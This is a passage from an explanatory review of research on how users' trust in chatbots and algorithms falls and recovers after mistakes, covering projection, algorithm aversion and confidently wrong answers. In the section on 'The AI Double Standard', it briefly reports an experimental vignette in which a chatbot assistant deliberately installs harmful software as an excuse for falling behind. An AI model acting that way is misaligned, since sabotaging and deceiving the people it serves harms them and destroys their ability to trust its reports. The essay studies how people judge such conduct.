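Final trust was lower the later the failure came. The benchmark formula can't produce this pattern because it only counts successes and failures. Everyone who saw a failure also saw two successes, so under the formula their final beliefs should have been the same whatever the order.

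Recency explains the low scores after a late failure more simply than the idea that two earlier successes had raised expectations. People in the late-failure group had just watched the chatbot fail when they scored it, while the others had seen it succeed since. Giving recent answers more weight is also sensible if the system might have changed. If raised expectations had made the late failure a greater shock, it should have felt worse, but how people felt just after the failure did not differ reliably with its position. The drop to 3.8 for sensitive tasks is consistent with a greater shock, and with only 30 to 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Asking about overall trust after every task would have helped to separate the two explanations.

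Participants also rated their trust in the chatbot for each task. Trust averaged between 1.0 and 1.2 for the failed task, where the chatbot had given no help, which was almost the lowest possible score. For the next task, which the chatbot completed, trust was between 5.0 and 6.1. In Lee and See's terms, participants' trust had high functional specificity. Participants concluded that the chatbot couldn't handle that one request rather than that it was useless, although their overall trust did suffer.

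Surprisingly, the sensitivity of the tasks made no reliable difference to overall trust, perhaps because nobody's own money was at risk. When the chatbot failed, it said that it couldn't help, whereas the chatbot in Husk's video insisted on a wrong answer. People may well react differently to the two kinds of failure.

### Does human likeness deepen the fall or soften it?

If people expect more of a chatbot that seems more human, its slips should disappoint them more. Grimes, Schuetzler and Giboney (2021), in *Mental models and expectation violations in conversational AI interactions*, tested part of this claim on 175 people. They told some that they were chatting with a computer and others that it was a person, and they gave the agent either good or poor conversational skills. People's expectations affected their evaluations of the agent beyond the effect of its performance. According to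 *Conversational Agents or Human Interaction?* (2021), a summary from the C. T. Bauer College of Business, where Grimes worked, people expected more when they thought the agent was human, and low expectations tended to soften the effect of a disappointment.

Believing that an agent is human is an extreme case. *Blame the Bot* (Crolic and colleagues, 2022) studied customers who dealt with openly artificial service bots. Følstad and colleagues cite its finding that customers who arrived angry responded badly to human-like bots. Crolic and colleagues attributed this to violated expectations, because the bots' human-like features had led customers to expect more effective help than they got. Customers who were not angry did not react this way.

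De Visser and colleagues (2016), by contrast, found in *Almost Human* that trust held up better when the adviser was more human-like, especially when participants were more uncertain. The advice came from a computer, an avatar or a human, and gradually became less reliable.

These findings are compatible if human likeness matters most when a failure is hard to interpret. During a gradual decline, each bad piece of advice could be bad luck, and a person who sees the adviser as human-like can give it the benefit of the doubt. In the formula for Oliver's theory, k is high, so expectations raise perceived performance. Burgoon's theory leads to the same prediction, because people consider the partner's value when a violation is ambiguous. An unmistakable slip removes the ambiguity, so only the higher standard for a human-like adviser remains. Anger may have the same effect, since an angry customer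 is unlikely to give the benefit of the doubt.

Under the benchmark, human likeness could raise either the prior belief p, which makes the fall larger, or the strength of that belief S, which makes the fall smaller. At p = 0.9, doubling S from 10 to 20 roughly halves the fall, from eight points to four. People know that competent humans sometimes perform badly, so they may hold their opinion of a human-like adviser more firmly than that of a machine.

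The studies also measured different things. Crolic and colleagues measured customers' satisfaction and their opinion of the company, while de Visser and colleagues measured trust in an adviser. To settle the matter, a single experiment would have to vary both human likeness and the kind of failure, comparing a gradual decline with one obvious mistake. If the first explanation is right, human likeness will probably do more harm than good for a chatbot that writes fluently and then miscounts letters.

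### Setting expectations in advance

If high expectations make a slip worse, designers can try lowering them beforehand. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, tested this with an assistant that looked for meeting requests in emails and was only 50% accurate. People accepted it more readily when the design prepared them for its mistakes, for example by showing how accurate it was. Lew and Walther cite earlier research with a similar result. People rated an artificial agent better when someone had set their expectations at the start and the agent met them, and worse when nobody had set any. Setting expectations made no difference to how people rated human partners.

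Low expectations don't guarantee success, though. *The importance of context* (Krishna, 2021) applies the metaphor study's results to real chatbots. Mitsuku, described as a five-time winner of a Turing Test competition, projected high competence, and its users abandoned it. Xiaoice projected warmth and attracted millions of users. Microsoft's Tay, described as having "zero chill", projected little warmth and attracted many abusive users. These three products differed in much more than their descriptions, so they illustrate the experiment's results but add little evidence for them.

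A notice that says little about accuracy may not help. Nordqvist reports that some participants in the shopping study also saw a cue about the system's transparency, but it did not significantly reduce the sense of violation after a false recommendation. Participants who *felt* the system was transparent did react differently, but they reported this after reading the scenario, so their reaction to the error may have influenced that feeling.

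Even an effective warning can make users trust a chatbot too little. On the benchmark, lowering a user's prior belief from 0.9 to 0.6 reduces the fall after one failure, but it also makes the user less willing to rely on the chatbot from the start. If the chatbot is in fact right 90% of the time, the warning guarantees undertrust now to reduce a loss of trust that may never happen. A more specific warning, such as "often miscounts letters", would avoid much of this problem because it would lower expectations only for the task on which the chatbot is weak. A user who had read it would not be surprised by the "seventeen" exchange.

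### When a chatbot changes without making a mistake

A chatbot can also violate expectations when all its answers are correct. After a company updates the model, the chatbot may suddenly become terser, colder or more cautious. Users expected the old manner to continue, so the change is a violation by Burgoon's definition, and those who liked the old manner will judge it a bad one.

Saenger, Kuchmaner and Bateman (2024) found in *Betrayed by AI* that people can feel betrayed by a virtual assistant, and that this makes them feel uncomfortable and less close to it.

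There is little direct evidence about updates. Shang and Liu (2025), in *Mutual Wanting in Human–AI Interaction*, collected 937 Reddit comments from before the release of OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025 and 21,474 from after it. The average tone, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.479 to 0.435. Only 2.23% of all the comments explicitly mentioned a violated expectation (e.g. "Used to work better"), and words of trust were more than ten times as common as words of betrayal. AI models did most of the research, and some of the results are implausible, such as an average length of 8 for GPT-5's test replies, compared with 1,018 for GPT-4o's. The comments also came from whoever chose to post, so they can't show how any one person's trust changed. At most, they suggest that the release made the mood on these forums slightly worse.

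On the benchmark, a change of manner is a reason to lower S, as is a first try of the voice mode, but it is no direct reason to lower p because it is not a failure. If S drops from 40 to 2 for a user who still expects 90% accuracy, the next wrong answer should lower their trust by 30 points instead of two. Someone who gives up on a chatbot after one mistake may therefore be reacting reasonably if the mistake comes soon after the chatbot has started to seem like a different system.

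## Why does one strange mistake count for more than an ordinary one?

The benchmark formula only counts failures, so it gives a miscounted letter the same weight as a wrong answer to a university physics question, but few users would. A person who can't count the e's in "seventeen" probably can't do physics either, and many people seem to reason about chatbots the same way. This is human projection, the assumption that what is easy or hard for people is also easy or hard for an AI. Even a user who reasons flawlessly from this assumption can lose far too much trust.

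### Inferring ability from one failure

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned this reasoning into a model. The user assumes that the system has a single level of ability within a field such as mathematics, and that each task has a level of difficulty. Higher ability makes success more likely on every task, and greater difficulty makes it less likely. The user can't see the system's ability, so they use Bayes' rule to infer it from successes and failures. Item response theory, which designers of standardised tests use to estimate students' proficiency, makes much the same assumptions.

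The model also assumes that a failure on an easy task is stronger evidence of low ability than a failure on a hard one. If p(θ, δ) is the chance that an agent with ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty δ, the ratio

[1 − p(high θ, δ)] / [1 − p(low θ, δ)]

has to rise as δ rises. Able and poor agents then fail hard tasks at fairly similar rates, while easy tasks separate them. (The 2025 version of the paper prints this inequality the other way round, which would reverse its own prediction.)

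Suppose a user is 90% sure that a system is able. An able system fails an easy task 1% of the time and a poor one fails it 20% of the time. On a hard task, the failure rates are 40% and 60%. If the system fails the easy task, the probability that it is able becomes

(0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.20) = 0.31.

If it fails the hard task instead, the probability is

(0.9 × 0.40) / (0.9 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.60) = 0.86.

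The table adds what the user should then expect from the next task.

| | Before any failure | After failing an easy task | After failing a hard task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that the system is able | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.86 |
| Expected success on the next easy task | 97% | 86% | 96% |
| Expected success on the next hard task | 58% | 46% | 57% |

After the easy failure, the user thinks the system is probably poor, but should still expect it to complete 86% of easy tasks. Someone who deletes the app just because it is probably poor may therefore be overreacting, even by their own estimates. The easy failure also lowers the user's expectations for hard tasks, so miscounting one letter can make a chatbot seem worse at physics.

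This is sound reasoning about people, because people who fail easy tasks usually fail hard ones too. Whether it is sound for an AI depends on whether the AI's errors follow human difficulty. Dreyfuss and Raux describe the difficulty that a user perceives as a weighted average:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI.

λ ranges from 0, when the user doesn't project at all, to 1, when they project completely. The formula follows if the user has only a vague impression of what is hard for the AI and combines it with what they know about people. The vaguer the impression, the larger λ should be.

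Suppose instead that the AI's errors don't depend on how hard a task is for humans. An able AI fails 20% of tasks, and a poor one fails 40%. One failure on any task should then lower the user's belief that the AI is able from 0.90 to 0.82. A user who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI, using the failure rates from the earlier example, would lower it to 0.31 after a failure on an easy task, which is far too low, and to 0.86 after a failure on a hard one, which is slightly too high.

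### Do people judge an AI's mistakes this way?

In August 2023, Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT answered 82% correctly, compared with 67% for the average person. It failed about one problem in five whether people found the problem easy or hard, so a problem's difficulty for people did not predict whether ChatGPT would fail it.

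That December, 911 participants judged ChatGPT and another 222 judged a randomly chosen person. Each participant solved ten problems and estimated the chance that ChatGPT, or the person, had got each one right. They expected more of ChatGPT overall, 80% against 64%, but expected it to fail on the same problems as people. For every ten points of added difficulty, their estimates fell by about three points for ChatGPT and by more than six for a person. Much of this difference may come from a belief that machines are good at maths, rather than from a weaker tendency to judge ChatGPT as people judge each other. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about the person, estimates fell at nearly the same rate as for ChatGPT.

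The next part of the experiment more closely resembled seeing a chatbot slip. Participants estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, then revised their estimate after learning whether it had solved a different problem that was either very easy or very hard. As the model predicts, estimates fell further after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and rose further after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one.

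The difference between the two kinds of failure was small. Each extra point of difficulty made the fall 0.076 points smaller, which comes to about five points between the easy and hard problems participants saw, compared with about eleven when they judged a person. So participants held an easy failure against ChatGPT less than against a person. The design may have reduced the effect, because participants always predicted the outcome of a hard problem. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people also generalise directly between similar tasks, and an easy problem has little in common with a hard one.

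Nobody had told the participants that ChatGPT's errors were unrelated to how hard people find a task, and human difficulty was a reasonable first guess at where ChatGPT would fail. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore leave open whether projection is a bias. A user who learned about every task separately would avoid the mistakes projection causes but would need many more observations.

Two experiments from 2006 tested the effect of easy errors in a much simpler system, an automated aid that helped people detect targets. In the first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, it erred either on difficult trials alone or on easy ones as well, and the errors were either misses or false alarms. People who saw the aid fail on easy trials trusted it less and disagreed with it more on the difficult trials, where help is most useful, so their overall performance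 suffered. Misses and false alarms had similar effects, so the loss of trust depended on how obvious the right answer had been.

### Equally useless answers

A mistake can be strange even when the task isn't easy. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org, matches each question to an answer that the site's staff have checked, so its mistakes are good answers to the wrong question. Dreyfuss and Raux searched real conversations for cases where two users asked the same thing in different words and Dewey misunderstood both. For example, when two users asked which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey told one where in the car to install a seat and gave the other an answer about brands of baby food.

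Parents rated how useful each answer was and estimated the chance that a reasonable human would have misunderstood the question in the same way. The researchers kept five pairs in which the answers were equally useless but one was clearly more reasonable.

In the summer of 2024, each of 905 current or expecting parents saw five conversations. The first three contained useful answers and the last two useless ones. Half the participants saw the more reasonable mistakes, and half saw the less reasonable ones. Trust dropped in both groups, but it dropped 75% more after the less reasonable mistakes, and participants' estimates of Dewey's accuracy dropped 80% more.

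At the end, participants could choose a link to either the chatbot or a collection of parenting articles. Of those who had seen reasonable mistakes, 49% chose the chatbot, compared with 39% of those who had seen unreasonable ones. Over the next three weeks, 3.3% of the first group and 1.3% of the second asked Dewey a question. Those percentages represent only about 15 and 6 people, so the choice of link is the more reliable result.

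This is the best evidence that strangeness itself reduces trust, because the two groups saw the same number of failures and got equally little help from them. The effect is also much larger than in the maths experiment. But part of it could arise because the first group noticed fewer of the failures. The researchers had warned the people who rated usefulness that some answers look useful at a glance. A parent who skims advice on installing a car seat might mistake it for an answer, but nobody would make that mistake with a reply about baby food. Some participants in the first group may have trusted Dewey more simply because they had counted fewer failures.

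The participants were also reading other people's conversations. Someone who had used Dewey for months would have many more good answers to weigh against the baby food.

### When projection leads to too much trust

Projection can also inflate trust, because it makes success at a hard task seem like proof of all-round ability. In August 2024, Dreyfuss and Raux ran an experiment with two sets of maths problems. The AI got 66% of each set right, while people got 78% of the grade-school problems right but only 23% of the high-school ones. It was therefore best to use the AI for the harder high-school problems and people for the grade-school ones.

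Participants decided 60 times, 30 for each set, whether to give a problem to a person or the AI. After each decision, they saw whether their pick had succeeded. They then made a final choice for ten more problems of each kind. For 59 participants, the AI was called Morgan, had a human-like logo and appeared to type its answers. The other 58 used the same AI, presented as a "black box" without human features.

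According to the model, a user who projects completely can never settle on the best policy. This user assumes that an AI that beats people at hard problems has more ability than people, and so must beat them at easy problems too. The user therefore ends up giving the AI all the problems or none. Giving it none is always stable, because someone who never consults the AI sees no results that could change their mind.

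In the final choice, 34% of those who had worked with Morgan gave the AI every problem, compared with 15% of those who had worked with the black box. The best policy was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group. Giving the AI every problem leads to about one extra wrong answer for every ten easy problems. The black box also lowered people's confidence in the AI from the start, but this explained only part of the difference.

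More than half of Morgan's users chose a policy that, under the model, no one who projects completely would choose, so most people project partially or learn to stop. The evidence for the black box's advantage is also weaker than these figures suggest. In an earlier sample of 309 people, fewer participants gave the black box everything, but no more chose the best policy. Many seem to have misjudged which problems people find hard, so the researchers labelled the problems by school level in the second sample.

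The result bears on whether human likeness softens or worsens the reaction to a mistake. If a name and a logo encourage people to project, they should make an absurd mistake more damaging and a brilliant answer more persuasive. But the experiment shows only that people relied on Morgan too widely. It did not test how they reacted to a single bizarre error.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) explain how such generalising can make a better model less useful. One model might only do arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second is better because it can answer everything the first can and more. A user who learns that the first model only does arithmetic will use it only for that and get no wrong answers. If the same user decides that the second model is good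 at mathematics in general, they will also give it single-variable calculus questions, and it will get all of those wrong.

Vafa and colleagues then combined a statistical model of how people generalise with the actual performance of several language models. Larger models did better on the questions people would choose to give them when mistakes mattered little. But when mistakes mattered a lot, the most capable models could do worse, because a short exchange had left people overconfident about them.

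### How far distrust spreads to other tasks

Seeing a model answer one question usually doesn't change how well people expect it to answer an unrelated one. Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had responded to another question, and asked again. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate.

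To study the exceptions, the researchers trained a program to find pairs that were likely to change people's minds and focused the survey on them. They collected 18,972 responses covering 79 kinds of task. The program predicted fairly well which pairs would matter, so people's generalisations follow a pattern. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people assume maths and physics draw on related abilities, and maths and literature on different ones. If so, miscounting the letters in a word might damage trust in a chatbot's spelling or arithmetic but not in its restaurant tips.

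People do, however, expect an AI's abilities to be more similar to one another than a person's are. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and maths. After each set, participants estimated how many questions another person or an AI system had got right. The researchers had chosen language models that were about as accurate as the people in each subject. Even so, participants who never saw the results expected the AI to beat their own score by 3.0 questions out of 12, and another person to beat it by only 0.8.

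Two-thirds of the participants saw the other party's real score after every set. They still behaved as if skill in one subject predicted skill in the others much more strongly for an AI than for a person, although the true correlations were similar. When a weak AI scored badly in the first round, participants lowered their estimates by a similar amount for all four subjects, even maths and video games, where their first estimates had been too low on average. Their distrust spread to tasks on which the AI deserved more trust.

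The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Kelly and colleagues reported scores for whole subjects, and a score on 12 questions is much stronger evidence than a single answer. Their participants also learned to tell the subjects apart to some degree. This fits the customer-service experiment by Følstad and colleagues, where trust fell mainly for the failed task. So a single mistake probably lowers trust in the chatbot mostly for tasks that seem similar, and to a lesser extent overall.

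### Social blunders and technical failures

Some strange mistakes are failures of tact rather than reasoning. In *Off the Mark*, Mueller, Kuester and von Janda (2022) found that people reacted less negatively to an AI's minor social errors than to its minor technical ones. Participants imagined asking a voice assistant for a joke in front of family and friends. In the technical-error versions, the assistant either asked for the request three times and gave up, or did not respond. In the social-error versions, it told either an offensive joke about blondes or a racist joke. The table gives average ratings out of seven from their second experiment, which had 339 participants.

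| What the assistant did | Competence | Intention to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for the request three times, then gave up | 4.24 | 3.35 |
| Did not respond | 4.16 | 3.52 |
| Told an offensive joke about blondes | 5.10 | 4.62 |
| Told a racist joke | 4.03 | 2.35 |

An assistant that told an inoffensive joke scored 5.33 for competence, which did not differ reliably from the score for the joke about blondes. Mueller and colleagues argue that people expect machines to be able to reason but not to have social sense, so a technical failure violates their expectations while a small lapse of taste doesn't. However, the racist joke lowered people's willingness to use the assistant more than either technical failure did.

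A simpler explanation is that the assistant in the blonde version at least told a joke, whereas both technical failures left the user with nothing. That would also explain why it hardly mattered which technical failure occurred. None of the versions contained a confident wrong answer, so the experiment can't show whether people would judge a miscounted letter more harshly than a tasteless remark. It also had no version with a human assistant, so it can't show whether people forgive a tactless machine more readily than a tactless person. If Mueller and colleagues' explanation is right, though, users don't project every human trait onto a machine, since they expect it to be able to count but not to be tactful.

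### From one system to all of them

Someone who stops trusting one chatbot may also stop trusting its competitors. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments on American public services, with 3,724 participants. Participants learned that an algorithm or an official had made an error, such as miscalculating benefits, and then judged a different algorithm or official. They generalised the failure more readily from one algorithm to another than from one person to another.

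Longoni and colleagues attribute the difference to people's tendency to see members of groups they don't belong to as interchangeable. One member's failure then becomes evidence about all of them. People tend to see algorithms as outsiders in this sense. In a survey, 300 people rated how far they belonged to the same group as various algorithms and human officials doing the same jobs. The average was 1.86 out of 7 for the algorithms and 5.34 for the humans. Government agencies build their own systems or buy them from different suppliers, so the systems probably have less in common than people assume.

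When one assistant deliberately does wrong, people also judge assistants like it as more likely to act immorally. In Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025), *The AI Double Standard*, participants read about a chatbot or a human personal assistant who either did routine work or deliberately installed harmful software as an excuse for falling behind. They then rated how likely chatbot assistants or human assistants in general were to act immorally. On a seven-point scale, the misconduct raised the average rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbots and from 2.67 to 3.49 for humans. The rise was somewhat larger for chatbots, but with about 720 participants the difference was not statistically reliable.

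A second experiment, with 684 people, named the assistant Ezal and asked about AIs or humans in general. This time, Ezal's misconduct made people think worse of all AIs when Ezal was an AI, but not of all humans when Ezal was a human. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard. It might also be a sensible response to limited experience. Most people have met hundreds of humans but know only a few AI systems, so one more bad human barely changes their view of humans in general. In the benchmark, S is large for humanity and small for AI.

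These experiments used short stories, and sabotage is very different from a counting error. Manoli and colleagues also measured moral judgments, not trust. The findings on government algorithms are closer to an ordinary chatbot mistake, but people can't choose between those systems. Some spread of distrust between chatbots is reasonable, because different products can run on the same underlying model or share weaknesses from similar training. The spread is excessive when a user treats a fault peculiar to one product as a fault of AI in general.

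### Does projection still mislead people?

The maths results come from a 2023 model that later models have far surpassed, but greater accuracy alone doesn't make projection correct. The strength of a mistake as evidence depends on how much more likely a poor system is than an able one to make it. If an able AI fails 2% of all tasks, easy or hard, and a poor one fails 4%, one failure still lowers the user's belief that the AI is able from 0.90 to 0.82, just as it did with failure rates of 20% and 40%. An absurd error becomes more surprising as it becomes rarer, but rarity alone doesn't make it stronger evidence. Projection becomes accurate only if the remaining errors fall mainly on tasks that people also find hard, and the "seventeen" exchange shows that some don't.

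Projection also doesn't seem to fade as people use AI more. In He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, participants made economic choices about risk, waiting for a reward, sharing money with others and similar matters. They then predicted what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. In every problem, the average prediction was closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose, and individual participants tended to predict that it would choose as they had. Dreyfuss and Raux's model implies that projection should fade as people learn what is hard for an AI, but participants who had used AI more did not predict its choices any better. However, the choices had no right answers, so the study measured projection of preferences, which may behave differently from projection of difficulty.

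An absurd mistake can be more informative now than it was in 2023 if one product name covers both strong and weak models, as it did in Husk's video. Suppose, using the numbers from the first example, that a product uses a strong model for 90% of its answers and a weak one for the rest, and that the two fail easy tasks 1% and 20% of the time. After an absurd mistake, the chance that the strong model gave the answer is only 0.31. A listener who hears the chatbot miscount the e's is therefore right to suspect that a weak model is answering. The mistake is good evidence against the voice mode, but poor evidence against the written chatbot they have used for a year.

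## Do people abandon a machine after seeing it err?

Someone who hears a chatbot miscount the e's in "seventeen" may think less of it but still use it the next morning. Psychologists have studied whether people give up on a machine after seeing it make a mistake, mostly with simpler systems such as target detectors and forecasting formulas. The experiments support a weaker claim than the usual conclusion, which is that people do give up on the machine, even when it performs better than they do.

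### Detection aids and forecasting models

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, examined why people sometimes use automated aids too much and sometimes too little. In three studies, students at Cameron University in Oklahoma used an aid to look for camouflaged soldiers in photographs. Students with little experience of the aid thought it was reliable. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers explained why the aid might go wrong. Students given an explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, sometimes more than was justified.

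Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named the effect in *Algorithm Aversion*. In five experiments with 2,367 participants, people and a statistical model forecast the same outcomes from the same information. In three of the experiments, they forecast how well business students had done, using facts such as the students' test scores and work experience. In the other two, they forecast where each US state ranked for airline passengers.

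Some participants first watched the model make 10 or 15 forecasts and saw the correct answer after each. Others made their own forecasts and saw the correct answers, some did both, and a control group did neither. All participants then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus, except in one experiment, where they chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's.

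The model was always the better choice, because people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the airline rankings. *Reproducing the original findings*, an online reanalysis of the published data, gives exact counts for the largest experiment, which used the airline task.

| What participants had seen | Number who chose the model | Share |
|---|---|---|
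| No forecasts | 145 of 267 | 54% |
| Their own forecasts | 157 of 261 | 60% |
| The model's forecasts | 111 of 253 | 44% |
| Both | 106 of 255 | 42% |

With the groups combined in pairs, 57% of people who hadn't seen the model's errors chose it, compared with 43% of those who had. The difference is much too large to be chance, but it amounts to about one person in seven. More than two in five of those who hadn't seen the model make a mistake rejected it, and about the same share of those who had seen several chose it.

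Participants were more forgiving of their own errors than of the model's. Those who saw both sets of forecasts missed by 8.3 ranks on average, while the model missed by 4.4. Yet seeing their own errors did not make people significantly less likely to bet on themselves. In an experiment where the human forecasts came from another participant, seeing that person's errors did not significantly reduce bets on them either, although it did make people less confident in them.

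The evidence is less clear on whether participants lost too much trust in the model. The control group expected it to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right. People who had watched it make forecasts expected about 15, and it actually got 6. Seeing errors made these expectations more accurate, though still too optimistic. But it made estimates of the model's typical error less accurate. The control group expected the model to miss by 5.1 ranks and people who had seen both sets of forecasts expected 6.5, when the true figure was about 4.3.

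Even so, people who had seen both expected their own forecasts to miss by 8.3 ranks. On average they still believed the model was more accurate than they were, but 58% of them chose their own forecasts. Reliance changed most, and the change in trust explains only part of that change.

The model ranked only 12% of states exactly right, so someone who watched ten forecasts typically saw about nine misses, usually by a few ranks. The experiment therefore shows how people react when they discover that a forecaster is routinely imperfect, which is quite different from getting one bizarre answer after a year of good ones.

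### Aversion and appreciation

The finding has held up so far, though few people have repeated the experiment. *Replication report resources*, a guide for students, mentions one published replication of the largest experiment, in which Jung and Seiter (2021) found an effect of similar size. Dietvorst and colleagues ran the original experiment partly because some of their earlier, similar studies had given weaker results.

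*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people who had not seen an algorithm fail relied more on advice they thought came from an algorithm than on advice they thought came from other people. This contradicts the common use of the 2015 paper as proof that humans distrust algorithms in general. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and guessed again. The advice was always 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Participants moved 45% of the way towards it if they thought an algorithm had produced it, and 30% if they thought it came from other people. The same preference appeared when people predicted pop chart positions and romantic attraction. The researchers also asked 119 academics to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average they expected aversion to the algorithm.

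Logg and colleagues then reused the airline task without showing anyone past forecasts. 88% of participants chose the algorithm over another participant, and 66% chose it over their own estimate. Seventy experts in national security, by contrast, gave little weight to advice from any source, so they forecast less accurately than ordinary people who had the algorithm's advice.

Logg and colleagues point out that the two papers are compatible, because one studied people before they saw an algorithm err and the other studied them afterwards. They also cite work by Dijkstra from the late 1990s that is harder to reconcile with this explanation. People agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system" than when it came from a human, even after seeing the system make mistakes.

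MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies in which Lu, a management researcher at MIT, and his co-authors tried to reconcile such findings. People modestly preferred AI to humans, by 0.27 standard deviations, when they thought it was more capable and didn't think the task called for personal treatment. Otherwise they preferred humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. The preference for AI was stronger in what people said than in what they did.

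The meta-analysis compared AI with humans in general and did not examine reactions to errors. But if people's preferences depend on perceived capability, a mistake could turn a preference for AI into an aversion by convincing them that a human would do better. Miscounting a letter would easily convince people that a human is better at counting, but much less easily that a human is better at translating Japanese.

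Another meta-analysis distinguishes bystanders, who only evaluate advice, from people who must decide whether to follow it. Those who must decide strongly prefer human advice, according to *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, a summary from the American Marketing Association. Many experiments on chatbot errors make participants bystanders by having them read a scenario or someone else's conversation, so they may underestimate how readily real users turn to a person.

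### One choice for everything, or a new choice each time

Dietvorst and colleagues gave people one binding choice between the model's forecasts and a human's. The choice covered all ten paid forecasts in the experiments on business students and a single one in the airline experiments. With this design, a small change in opinion can produce a complete switch. Before seeing the model's errors, people were generally more confident in the model. Afterwards, their confidence in the two was often nearly equal, and most participants who were equally confident in both chose the human.

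Weißenberger, Prinz and Kotzian, in *Not So Averse After All*, criticise this standard test because it requires people to abandon their own forecast for the algorithm's. Few chatbot users face such a choice. They can ask for a draft and rewrite it, or use the chatbot for emails but not for arithmetic. Similarly, Dietvorst and his co-authors found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people used an imperfect algorithm more if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on various ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a fairly small overall effect size of 0.23.

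People can also change their minds over repeated decisions. In *Reducing Algorithm Aversion Through Experience* (2021), participants received feedback and pay for predicting whether a share price would rise or fall in each of 40 rounds. They became less averse to the algorithm as the rounds went on, even though they repeatedly saw it fail.

Leffrang, Bösch and Müller (2023), in *Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?*, tested the effect of one bad error more directly. They asked 87 people in the UK to protect a city from floods over ten rounds. In each round, participants forecast the water level, saw a forecast from an "algorithm" or a human "expert", and could then revise their own. The first round's advice was badly wrong, and following it cost participants 30% of their starting money. The advice in later rounds was good.

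The researchers expected people to turn against the algorithm more than against the expert after that first error, but found no evidence that they did. Over the later rounds, the weight people gave to the algorithm's advice grew faster than the weight they gave to the expert's. With 42 people in one group and 45 in the other, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Next to every forecast, participants also saw the adviser's average error over the previous 34 periods, which chatbot users don't see. In the benchmark's terms, this gave participants a large S, and so a good reason to treat one failure as an exception.

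### Confidently wrong answers

A chatbot usually states its answers without hedging, whether they are right or wrong. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023), in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, used a betting game to study how misplaced confidence affects trust. Each participant saw 60 questions with invented premises, so nobody could look up the answers. A simulated AI system answered each question and gave a confidence percentage. Participants judged whether the answer was right, bet up to ten cents on their judgment, and then learned whether the AI had been right.

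The system normally answered 70% of questions correctly and was usually more confident when it was right (45–85%) than when it was wrong (20–55%). One group saw only this normal behavior. Another saw it for ten questions, then saw five wrong answers given with 70–100% confidence, then 45 more normal questions.

Bets averaged seven cents in the first group and five in the second. The second group also got fewer bets right, 78% compared with 89%, and from then on earned about four cents per question, compared with about five for the first group. Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confidently wrong answers.

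| Confidently wrong answers | Estimated change in bets (cents) | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| 3 | −0.8 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| 5 | −1.4 | 5.4 | 5.3 |
| 7 | −1.2 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 9 | −0.9 | 5.6 | 5.8 |

The drop in bets after one confident error could easily have been chance, but three errors produced a reliable drop. Errors beyond the fifth did not lower bets further. The main comparison had only about 30 people per group, so a small effect of one error may have gone undetected.

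Bets had not recovered by the end of the game, although by the benchmark they should have, at least for answers in which the system was fairly confident. Before the bad run, a participant would have seen about five answers with more than 55% confidence, all right. After the run, the record for such answers was about five right and five wrong. The remaining 45 questions included roughly 24 more, all right, which brought the record to 29 out of 34, or 85%. Yet bets after question 40 were no higher than before it, which suggests that people gave those 24 right answers too little weight, though a cautious participant might still have feared another bad run.

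The loss of trust also spread to other types of question. In another version, the questions mixed trivia and maths, and the system was confidently wrong about only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents for that type and by 0.53 cents for the other. As in the studies of projection, people only partly distinguished between kinds of task.

Right answers given with too little confidence, between 10% and 40%, also lowered bets, though by less. Participants could bet that the system was wrong, so anyone who was sure an answer was false could have staked the full ten cents. Low bets therefore suggest that people no longer felt able to tell when the system was right. The game required participants to judge all 60 answers, so nobody could abandon the system.

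### What users remember

Unlike these participants, everyday users have a long history with one system and are free to stop using it. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, about half said that hallucinations had not changed their trust in ChatGPT, and nearly a third reported a large fall. These figures seem to cover all 187 respondents who used language models, but only 68% of them knew they had come across a hallucination. Some of those whose trust was unchanged may therefore have had no hallucination to react to, while respondent A99 and at least one other were reacting to the questionnaire itself.

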